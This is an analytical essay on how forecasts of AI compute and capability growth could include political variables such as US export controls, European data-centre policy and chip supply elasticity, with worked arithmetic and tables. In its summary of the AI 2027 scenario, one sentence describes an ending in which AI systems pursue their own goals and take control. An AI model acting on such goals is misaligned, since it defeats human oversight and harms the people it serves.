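# Adding Political Variables to Compute and Scaling Forecasts of AI Progress

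## How trend forecasts of AI progress work

Most quantitative forecasts of AI progress start from computing power. Forecasters measure how fast companies have increased the amount of computation used to train AI systems and assume that this growth will continue for some years. They then use the past relation between computing power and test scores to estimate what the resulting systems could do. This method, called trend extrapolation, has a fair record. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI, a research group that compiles much of the public data on AI's inputs, points out that extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy.

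A political variable is a quantity in a forecast that depends on decisions by governments, voters or armed forces, such as the number of advanced chips that the United States lets companies sell to China. A simple trend line has no political variables. Extending it means assuming that politics, including subsidies, sales bans and regulation, will keep having the same effect as in the years the data cover.

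### Compute and its units

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train, run and experiment with AI systems. The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a job in total FLOP. The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a company runs 100,000 of them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of peak speed, the job takes 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4, or roughly 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These assumptions are within the ranges in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs have probably followed, but companies now publish little about their newest models.

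Training sets a model's internal parameters, and inference runs the finished model for users. Before the final training run, companies use experimental compute for small-scale trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models they never release. These experiments cost more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The sample is small and the estimates have wide margins of error, but the pattern matters for forecasts about any country short of chips, because enough chips for one large run may be far too few for the experiments that make the run worth doing.

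Companies and countries own a mix of chips, so forecasters convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.2 million.

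H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic. Actual output also depends on software, the connections between chips, and memory, especially high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that leading AI chips need and few firms make. According to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* series, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A forecast of how many agents the world can run would be badly wrong if it used H100-equivalents alone.

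### Scaling laws

Trend forecasts use scaling laws to predict capability from compute. These are fitted curves that relate a model's error at predicting the next piece of text to the compute used to train it. In a common form, the error equals a floor plus a term proportional to C^(−a), where C is training compute and a is a small positive number. Each tenfold increase in compute then shrinks the part of the error above the floor by the same proportion, so steady improvement requires compute to keep multiplying. Forecasters therefore care more about the growth rate of compute than the amount.

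Most people care more about a model's useful skills than its prediction error, but training compute predicts those skills less closely. Epoch AI reports that scores on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, have risen by about 14% for each tenfold increase in training compute, and scores on a set of hard mathematics problems by about 19%. Differences in compute account for a little under half of the variation in GPQA scores between models (an R² of 0.45). On tests where models still score no better than chance, there is no trend to extrapolate.

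Changes of method can also steepen the curve. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's combined capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without such training, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Nobody could have read that jump off the compute trend. (Other forecasters measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.)

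### The growth product

The compute in one training run is a product of four factors:

training compute = spending on AI chips × chip performance per dollar × share of those chips in the run × duration of the run

Forecasters calculate total FLOP by multiplying the dollars spent on hardware, the FLOP per second each dollar buys, the fraction of that capacity used, and the running time in seconds. They then multiply by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation, to get effective compute. The growth factor of effective compute is the product of the growth factors of all these quantities.

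| Factor | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | about 1.7× | capital spending of the largest cloud companies, 2025–26 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× (range 1.36–1.66) | chips sold, 2023–25 |
| Share of chips in the largest run | about 1.4× | what the other rates imply |
| Duration of the run | 1.4× (1.3–1.5) | largest language models since 2020 |
| **Training compute** | **5× (4–6)** | largest language models since 2020 |
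| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× (2–6) | several estimates |
| **Effective compute** | **about 15×** | product of the two rows above |

The table is a rough reconciliation because its measurements cover different years, but some of the figures agree well. Spending growth of 1.7 times and performance growth of 1.49 times multiply to about 2.5 times a year, which matches Epoch AI's October 2026 finding for growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips since 2024. In 2023 that rate was about 6 times a year. The often-quoted growth of 4 to 5 times a year in training compute also depends on the years measured. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1 times a year for the most notable models since 2010, and the higher rate is for language models since 2020.

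Performance per dollar moves in jumps. Epoch AI found that it stayed almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Growth in any one year can therefore be far from the average.

The case for continued growth is weakest for training duration. A developer who trains for too long loses out to a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI calculates that this makes runs longer than about nine months wasteful, and that the trend would reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). According to some reports, the largest runs have already settled at about two months. Epoch AI's projection of model counts allows for this by assuming that duration grows only 1.13 times a year. It combines total spending and the share of chips into one factor, the price of the largest cluster, which grows about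 3 times a year. With performance per dollar growing 1.3 times a year, the product is 4.4, close to the 4.6 that the projection extends to a $200 billion cluster in 2030.

Algorithmic efficiency is the least certain of the factors. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that it grows between 3 and 6 times a year. The paper multiplies 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result, 11.25, down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. If training compute grows 5 times a year, the table's range for algorithmic efficiency implies that effective compute grows 10 to 30 times a year.

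### Why training runs can outgrow the supply of chips

Training compute has grown by a factor of 5 each year and new chip capacity by a factor of 2.5. Training compute can grow faster because a single run uses a small share of the world's chips. When Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030*, one frontier run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasted. If runs got no longer and all the extra growth came from using a larger share of chips, that share would have to double every year, reaching 80% in the fifth year. After that, a run could grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips.

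The companies that train these models can also expand by using a larger share of the world's AI compute. Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. They are moving in that direction. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI, compared with 1.7 times across the industry. Once their share can't grow further, compute at the leading companies can keep quadrupling only if the industry's capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, more than doubles annually.

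Large training runs also need many closely connected chips. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. If runs also lengthened by 1.4 times a year, the computation used in a run at a single site would grow 4.6 times a year.

In a forecast that includes politics, the effect of slower chip production depends on when total supply starts to limit the largest training runs. Before then, a government that slows the world's chip production may hardly affect those runs, because the richest companies can outbid other users. Restrictions on who may buy chips, however, can affect a particular company or country immediately. Once total supply is the limit, slower production anywhere in the supply chain affects the largest runs too.

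### Extrapolating over three years

If new capacity grows 2.5 times a year, the chips sold in the last quarter of 2029 would have 2.5³, or about 15.6, times the computing power of those sold in the last quarter of 2026. At 2 times a year, the multiple is 8. At 2.3, the rate in *AI in 2030* for installed capacity, it is 12.2. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3 times a year for total capacity since 2022 gives 36. Total capacity and quarterly sales are different quantities, but much of the gap comes from the starting date, because an estimate that starts in 2022 includes the surge of 2023. The October 2026 data also show signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

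Errors compound in the same way. A forecaster who uses a yearly multiplier of 2.5 when the true one is 2.25 will be 11% too high after one year and 37% too high after three. For training compute, the 90% interval of 4 to 6 times growth a year becomes 64 to 216 times over three years.

A trend forecast can include a political event as a one-time loss of capacity or as a change in the growth rate, and the difference between the two grows with the length of the forecast. Because capacity doubles every nine months, a shock that halves it once but leaves growth unchanged keeps it about nine months behind the original trend. A policy that lowers the annual growth multiplier from 2.5 to 2 leaves capacity at about half the original trend after three years and a third after five.

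### Where governments can act

Governments can influence spending more than the other factors. Industrial policy, which uses subsidies, tariffs, loans or procurement to build up chosen industries, can raise it. Regulation, recession or war can lower it by frightening investors.

Governments can change performance per dollar through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving access to goods or technology abroad. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to sell in China under American limits. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on an H20 in the third quarter of 2025 bought about a seventh as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Tariffs also lower performance per dollar by raising the price.

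The share of chips used in one training run depends partly on who is allowed to own them. A state could pool several companies' chips in a single project. It could also use a chokepoint, which is a stage of the supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that a state can cut others off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be one. The effect on other buyers depends on supply elasticity, which is how far production rises when demand rises. If supply is inelastic, a chip sold to one buyer is unavailable to another, and a ban moves chips between countries without reducing the total.

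Governments have little influence over how long training runs last, except by capping the FLOP in a run. They affect algorithmic efficiency indirectly, through visas for researchers, secrecy rules and the supply of compute for experiments. There is some evidence that algorithmic progress needs growing compute, in which case a chip shortage slows growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency.

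Two fields study decisions of this kind. International political economy (IPE) studies how states and markets shape each other across borders, which helps explain which governments can use a chokepoint and how their targets respond. Political-risk analysis estimates how likely political events are and what they would cost.

A forecaster can add political variables to a compute trend with conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of one thing given that another happens, such as China's compute if the United States bans chip sales. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy with a 30% chance of being adopted would cut growth in new capacity from 2.5 to 2 times a year for three years. New capacity would grow 8 times over that period with the policy and about 15.6 times without it, so the expected multiple is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 15.6, or about 13.3. Neither outcome produces 13.3, so anyone planning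 for one of them needs the separate figures as well as the average.

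## How existing forecasts treat politics

Most forecasters who extend compute trends to 2030 acknowledge that governments could change those trends. Some still study only the technical limits, and others mention political risks but assume that nothing will change. A few write scenarios in which governments act, or quantify a policy and calculate its effect.

### Forecasts that leave politics out

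In 2024 Epoch AI published *Can Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an estimate of how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training compute was growing about 4 times a year. Six more years at that rate would bring the largest run to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI then checked whether four technical limits would rule out a run of that size.

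| Limit | Supply by 2030 (80% interval) | Largest run it would allow, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in communication between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

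Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. It expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips.

Politics comes up mainly in the discussion of electric power, which covers only the United States. A training run on that scale would need about 6 GW, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a leading model of 2024, needed 27 MW. New transmission lines take about ten years and often meet political opposition, and new power plants were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Utility commissions might also stop AI companies from outbidding other customers. Epoch AI thought that these obstacles might ease, because politicians in both American parties wanted to approve energy projects faster. In a note, it added that developers might prefer to build elsewhere, for example in the United Arab Emirates, where permission is easier to get.

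The calculation has no separate variable for any of these political judgements. Epoch AI took growth forecasts from utilities and independent analysts and assumed that supply would not exceed them. The result therefore includes whatever those utilities believed about future permits, without stating it.

The omission is larger for chips. Epoch AI describes in detail how TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, planned to expand production. It also notes that a handful of companies dominate the supply chain, and infers that rival chip designers will face similar limits. But it doesn't discuss whether a war or a government could stop those companies' output, or cover export controls or tariffs. Its statistical model gives growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production a correlation of 0.5, because heavy investment would raise both, but no correlation in the model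 represents a political decision that would lower both.

Epoch AI also put investment decisions outside the scope of the study. The study estimates what companies could do if they chose to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and it is reasonable to leave most politics out of that question. However, anyone who cites 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as a prediction also assumes that no government will interfere.

### Forecasts that hold politics constant

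A year later, in *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI did predict that present trends would mostly continue, so that the largest runs of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP. The report lists tight regulation and changes in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend might break, and its chapter on investment adds recession and war. It then sets these events aside and discusses whether AI will earn enough to justify the spending.

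Epoch AI's version of trend extrapolation departs from the trend only for an obvious reason. An unlikely event therefore has no effect on the forecast, and neither do several unlikely events together. Suppose that by 2030 there is a 20% chance of strict regulation, a 10% chance of a deep recession and a 5% chance of a major war. None of these is an obvious reason to expect a break, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 32%.

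*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the RAND Corporation, covers expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work. It also largely assumes that investment and scaling will continue on their current path. It lists public backlash and regulatory intervention among the possible causes of another "AI winter", a period in which progress and funding dry up, but doesn't develop that scenario. It excludes both forecasts of how countries' AI capabilities compare and comparisons of national strategies. The summary mentions a crisis over Taiwan only as an example of an event that planners should prepare for even if they think it unlikely, and doesn't discuss its effect on the supply of chips.

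Sarma and colleagues go further in their recommendations than in their analysis. They argue that forecasts get little use in government partly because officials cannot learn from a bare probability how their own choices would affect the outcome. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. Answering such questions requires modeling the policies. Sarma and colleagues call for more econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology in forecasting, but they do not list political scientists.

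### Politics as a story

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, gives governments a central role. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races against its domestic rivals and a Chinese company, DeepCent. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI systems turn out to have goals of their own and take control. In the other, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of OpenBrain's American competitors and move most of their compute to OpenBrain. A committee of company leaders and government officials, including the president, ends up in charge, as one of the scenario's authors told Lawfare.

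The second ending is useful to forecasters because its Defense Production Act order greatly increases the compute available to one project without creating new chips, a mechanism that trend lines miss. In the scenario, advances in AI capability also change politics. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a co-author predicts that governments will face intense pressure to step in once AI masters cyberwarfare. He expects governments to treat AI companies more like uranium miners, without nationalising them.

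A story follows one path, however, and readers can't tell how likely each step is or what would happen if one were different. In the second ending of AI 2027, for example, the United States strikes a favourable deal with China's AI because that system is less capable and has less compute. China has less compute partly because of American export controls, so the terms of the deal depend on an assumption about how a US agency enforces its rules several years earlier.

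The scenario also leaves out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the political event that would most damage the supply of chips. A reader of the authors' blog expressed surprise that no version included one. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the balance of compute after such a war would depend on how quickly the United States and China could expand their own production, and that somebody should model it.

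### Policies with numbers attached

The scenario in AI 2027 relies on Dean's (2025) *Compute Forecast*, which projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean gets this rate by multiplying improvement in chip efficiency (1.35 times a year) by growth in production (1.65 times). He projects that China's share will stay at about 12%, based on an explicit political assumption that the United States will continue to enforce its export controls poorly and that smuggling will make up for much of what the controls block.

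The AI Futures Project gave more of the reasoning behind its scenario in *Why America Wins*. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expects little change through 2027. It also assumes that China will pool most of its chips in one national project with about 10% of the world's compute. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, had barely 1%. A decision in Beijing to pool chips would therefore give the leading Chinese project about ten times DeepSeek's share. Dean expects the whole world's compute to grow by about the same factor by the end of 2027.

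The AI Futures Project also makes a conditional forecast. If enforcement stays weak, the group expects a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. If the United States enforces its controls strictly, the group expects a strong lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond. The group argues for stricter enforcement in the same post, so it is not neutral, but it states what difference the policy would make and by when.

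Forecasters disagree widely about the size of such effects. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. The Center for a New American Security had earlier projected that companies limited to older, export-compliant chips could face a roughly tenfold cost penalty by 2027. The penalty would reach that size if buyers were limited to 2022 chips while performance per dollar improved about 1.6 times a year for five years. The two figures refer to different years, but much of the difference probably comes from enforcement. The lower figure allows for loopholes and smuggling, while the higher one applies to a company that can't get newer chips at all.

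Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* models a different policy, a European drive to build data centres. It forecasts that world AI capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. The annual growth factor falls from 2.2 to 1.25, mainly because only one company makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and its output is limited. The default case assumes that European policy stays as ambitious as it is now and that companies build most of the data centres they have announced. In the alternative, Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15% of the world's compute.

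| Share of world AI capacity in 2031 | Current European policy | Ambitious European policy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 60% |
| China | about 15% | about 13.5% |
| Europe | just over 5% | 15% |
| Rest of the world | about 11% | slightly lower |

The world total is the same in both cases because Europe 2031 assumes that supply is inelastic, with chipmakers already producing at close to full capacity. This is a good assumption for the next year or two but a weaker one over five years, because large European orders could persuade suppliers to build more factories. It holds until 2031 only if lithography machines are the limit and their maker can't speed up. The forecasters also concede that Europe might connect data centres to power faster or more slowly than other regions, which would change the total in a direction they can't predict.

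The choice of unit matters as much as the policy. Europe 2031 puts China's current share of world compute at about 11% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. Dean's 12% is in H100-equivalents, so it is more than double the comparable 5%. Part of the gap comes from Dean's definition, which includes chips that Chinese companies use in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The rest may be because his starting estimate was too high or because China's share has fallen.

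*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, can help users see what a policy would do, but they have to judge for themselves how likely the policy is. It is an integrated assessment model, a type that climate economists developed to link a physical system to the economy. In the model, investment pays for compute, compute produces more capable AI, AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, economic growth during automation reaches 2 to 20 times its historical average of about 3% a year. Users can change the parameters and add policy interventions. An intervention that cut investment early, for example, would also reduce the output that pays for later investment.

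### The case for leaving politics out

There are good arguments for ignoring politics in a compute forecast. Past growth took place under real governments, with their subsidies, trade disputes and regulations, so a trend line already includes their effects. Simple trends are also hard to beat, and forecasters who adjust them by judgement may do worse. Political events are so difficult to predict that guesses about them may add more error than they remove.

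A trend includes only the average effect of politics over the years the data cover. Suppose a country's compute triples each year without export controls and doubles each year with them. Over twelve years without controls and four years with them, compute grows by an average factor of about 2.7 a year. A forecaster who extends that average for three years predicts a 20-fold increase. If the controls stay in place, the real increase is 8-fold.

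Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, dates the start of the American chip controls to October 2022. Washington widened them in 2023 and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. Epoch AI's trend in training compute starts in 2010, so about three quarters of it comes from years without controls. This does little harm to a forecast of the world's largest training runs, because most are carried out by American companies, which the controls don't restrict. It is a serious problem for a forecast of Chinese compute. A trend that starts in 2024, such as Epoch AI's estimate that new chip capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, falls entirely within the period of controls, but it is too short to show how China or the chipmakers will adapt.

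Trends also can't include events that haven't happened. The data since 2010 contain no war over Taiwan and no international limit on training runs. If such a war had a 3% chance of starting each year, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in sixteen years. A peaceful record is therefore weak evidence that the risk is small.

The politics of a small industry may be a poor guide to the politics of a large one. A 27 MW cluster uses less power than many factories. A training run of several gigawatts needs more than the largest aluminium smelters, which draw about one gigawatt, and it gives local voters and regulators a reason to object. In July 2026 the *New York Times*, in an article quoted by Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, reported that the AI build-out had provoked a backlash. The article also cited Epoch AI's projection that the number of AI chips worldwide would grow from 20 million to about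 200 million by the end of 2028. If opposition grows with the size of the industry, continued growth will change the political conditions that produced the trend.

The argument that simple baselines are hard to beat has better support. Extending the 2020 trend gave a good estimate of the largest training run of 2024, and forecasts based on judgement have done badly in at least one prominent case. In August 2025 the market research firm Omdia forecast that growth in AI chip sales would slow sharply to less than 7% a year, taking sales from $207 billion in 2025 to $286 billion in 2030. If chip sales grew by a factor of 1.7 in 2026, as the capital spending of the largest cloud companies did, they passed Omdia's 2030 figure four years early.

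However, the baseline's success depends on what the forecaster measures and when the trend starts. Extending the 2023 growth rate of new chip capacity for three years would have predicted 216-fold growth by the end of 2026, about 14 times too much. The baseline's good record also covers only the size of the world's largest run, not national shares of compute. Forecasters can't avoid politics when they predict those shares; when Dean holds China's share constant, for example, he is making a forecast about American enforcement.

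The claim that political guesses add noise is strongest for specific rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three tiers with different access to American chips. Rhodium Group warned that the next administration might change it before it took effect that May, and the Trump administration did drop it. Any forecast that included the rule would have needed revising within months. Leaving politics out also makes little difference to a central estimate. A 10% chance that compute will halve lowers the expected amount by only 5%, whereas the range of growth rates in the previous section already produces a more than threefold spread after three years. The same 10% chance matters much more to a government or company planning for bad outcomes.

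Conditional forecasts avoid much of this noise, because forecasters can estimate what a policy would do without guessing whether it will happen. Rhodium Group uses a qualitative version. For each assumption behind American AI policy, its analysts list the forces that support it, the "arrestors" that could undermine it, and the developments to watch. One assumption is that chip controls will hold back China's own chip production. America's dominance in the most advanced manufacturing tools supports this assumption. One arrestor is that Dutch and Japanese companies still service the machines they have sold to Chinese factories.

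This method doesn't estimate compute, but it can reveal responses that a simple calculation would miss. Huawei's AI chips depended on Korean memory, but reporters had described the December 2024 ban on memory exports six months earlier, so Huawei had time to stockpile. A forecaster who subtracted the banned memory from China's supply on the day the rule took effect would have predicted the shortage too early.

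## Export controls and the division of chips between countries

A forecaster can turn a rule about chip sales into a number with one line of arithmetic. Over a year,

a country's new compute = legal imports + smuggled chips + chips rented abroad + home production

An export control directly limits legal imports, but it also changes smuggling, cloud rental and domestic production, so a forecaster who only subtracts the banned chips will usually overstate the loss. Chips rented from abroad need separate treatment. They add to the compute that a country's companies can use, but statistics that sort chips by owner or location count them under another country.

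### Nine scenarios for 2026

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (October 2025) forecasts how much new compute the United States and China would each get in 2026 under nine combinations of policy and supply. The Trump administration was then considering whether to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a planned chip with half the processing power of Nvidia's flagship B300 at about half the price. The Institute for Progress, the American think tank that published the forecast, opposed the sale. The forecast measures compute in B300-equivalents, each worth about 3.8 H100-equivalents.

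IFP expected American chip companies to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, mostly in Taiwanese factories. It assumed that the installed stock of Nvidia chips, 3.34 million, would grow to 2.3 times its size that year, adding 4.34 million chips. It then divided that number by Nvidia's 63% share of the packaging capacity that all such chips need. The political scenarios therefore rest on an ordinary trend extrapolation. For China, IFP averaged two estimates of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000, and added 50% for other Chinese designers, for a total of about 167,000. It also assumed that American companies buy 75% of the chips that don't go to China and that companies in partner countries buy the rest.

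| Policy | US chips reaching China (million B300-equivalents) | China's total new compute | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 0.17 | 31× | 31× |
| Ban, 4% smuggled | 0.28 | 0.44 | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| Conservative sales | 1.13 | 1.30 | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| Baseline sales | 1.95 | 2.12 | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| Aggressive sales | 3.10 | 3.27 | 1.6× | China ahead, 1.1× |

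The ratios are IFP's, and the quantities follow from its assumptions. In the conservative row, IFP assumes China can buy 26% of Nvidia's 4.34 million, or 1.13 million, because China supplied 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls began in 2022. Home production brings China's total to 1.30 million. If chipmakers expand to fill the Chinese orders, American companies still get 75% of 6.89 million, or 5.17 million, for a ratio of 4.0. If chipmakers can't expand, only 5.76 million are left for everyone else, so American companies get 4.32 million and the ratio is 3.3.

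In the aggressive case, China buys from all American chip companies, not just Nvidia. For the version with elastic supply, IFP writes that China buys 31% of planned production, but the ratio of 1.6 is correct only if China buys 45%. The 31% is China's share of sales after production has expanded to meet its orders (45 ÷ 145).

The ratio of 31 is the least reliable number in the table because its denominator is small and uncertain. It would be 56 with the lower estimate of Huawei's output and 22 with the higher one. In the conservative case, the same estimates give ratios of 4.2 and 3.8. Once China can buy American chips in large numbers, its domestic production hardly affects the 2026 result.

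Supporters of selling American chips to China say the sales would take customers from Huawei and so slow China's own chip industry. IFP replies that Huawei is short of production capacity, not customers. The dispute makes little difference to a one-year forecast, because even if sales wiped out Chinese production, the American advantage in the conservative case would rise only from 4.0 to 4.6. It could matter a good deal for a forecast of 2030, since revenue from the customers Huawei lost in 2026 might have funded new factories.

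A limit on the speed of each chip may also do less than it seems to, because a buyer can link two B30As for every B300. IFP estimates that this buyer would pay 1.1 times as much for servers, twice as much for networking and 0.8 times as much for energy. Weighted by their shares of a training cluster's cost (71%, 19% and 10%), these figures give an overall cost 1.24 times that of a B300 cluster. Slower chips hold a country back mainly when they are also poor value, as the H20 was, or when the seller can supply only a few of them.

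### What supply elasticity changes

IFP calculated only the two extremes. A forecaster can cover the cases in between with

US advantage = 0.75 × (P − (1 − e) × S) ÷ (H + S)

where P is planned American production, S the American chips that reach China, H China's home production, and e the share of S that chipmakers cover by making more. Supply is fully elastic at e = 1 and fully inelastic at e = 0. Halfway between them, the conservative case gives 3.7.

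Supply elasticity affects the ratio much less than the decision to sell does. It matters more for how much compute American companies get. Inelastic supply reduces their new chips by 16% in the conservative case and 45% in the aggressive case. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, those losses put American buyers about two months and eight months behind schedule, respectively.

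Supply in 2026 was probably closer to inelastic. One reason IFP gives is that Chinese companies that can buy chips may stop renting them from American cloud companies, which would then need fewer chips themselves. Legal imports would then partly replace rentals, and a forecaster who added the two without adjusting for this would count some demand twice.

In January 2026 the US government tried to guarantee elastic supply by law. It agreed to consider licences to export the H200 to China, an older chip with about a quarter of the B300's processing power. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires exporters to certify that Chinese orders will not divert factory capacity from American customers. It also caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at 50% of shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States. The cap is easy to put into a model, but American buyers are abandoning the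 H200, and the limit will stop growing once they have moved to newer chips.

### Four years of American chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, issued the first of the current chip rules on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first major revision of those rules, describes the original as aimed at China's military modernisation and surveillance. The table lists the main steps since then.

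| Date | Step | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China | Tighter |
| 17 October 2023 | Wider controls, which also cover Chinese companies' units abroad | Tighter |
| 29 March 2024 | Corrections to the 2023 rules | – |
| 5 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Tighter |
| 15 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
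| 16 January 2025 | Duty on chip factories to check who their customers are | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Framework | Looser |
| July 2025 | Promise to grant H20 licences | Looser |
| 30 September 2025 | Extension of blacklists to affiliates of listed companies | Tighter |
| 10 November 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | Looser |
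| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 | Looser |
| 9 April 2026 | Later deadline in the rule on factories' customers | – |
| 31 May 2026 | Reminder that Chinese companies' units abroad need licences | – |
| 19 November 2026 | Controls on remote access to chips | Tighter |

Export controls changed twelve times, not counting corrections, a moved deadline and a reminder, which left the basic policy as it was. Eight changes tightened the controls and four loosened them. The eleven intervals between changes span just over 49 months, averaging four and a half months each. At that rate, about eight more changes would occur during a three-year forecast period starting today.

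Changes to the export controls have been unevenly spaced, which the average rate doesn't show. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a trade-law firm's summary of the 2023 package, told exporters to expect updates at least once a year, and for a while that was about right. There were two changes in the first 26 months, nine between December 2024 and January 2026, and then none for ten months. An estimate of the pace made in late 2024 would have been far too low, and one made in January 2026 would have been too high.

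Reversals were also common. The United States withdrew or suspended three of the tighter measures (the diffusion framework, the H20 requirement and the affiliates rule), each within about four months of introducing it. The H20 requirement was an effective ban for about three months. BIS imposed it by letter to Nvidia, without publishing a rule, so anyone tracking only the *Federal Register* would have missed it. The affiliates rule lasted six weeks before BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended it until November 2026.

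The government reversed three of seven tightenings almost immediately, not counting the newest rule, which is only weeks old. This is a tiny sample from an unusual period, and one administration made all three reversals, two of them of its own decisions. Even so, it shows that a forecaster shouldn't treat a new control as permanent when it is announced. The rules that lasted, such as those of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, restricted China and a few other countries, whereas the diffusion framework also put allies under licence limits.

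### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent abroad the chips that they couldn't buy. King (2026) calculated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's AI compute. In IFP's scenario of a ban with smuggling, an extra 60% would raise China's new compute from 0.44 to 0.71 million B300-equivalents. The American advantage would fall from 11.7 times to about 7 times, before subtracting the rented chips from the American total.

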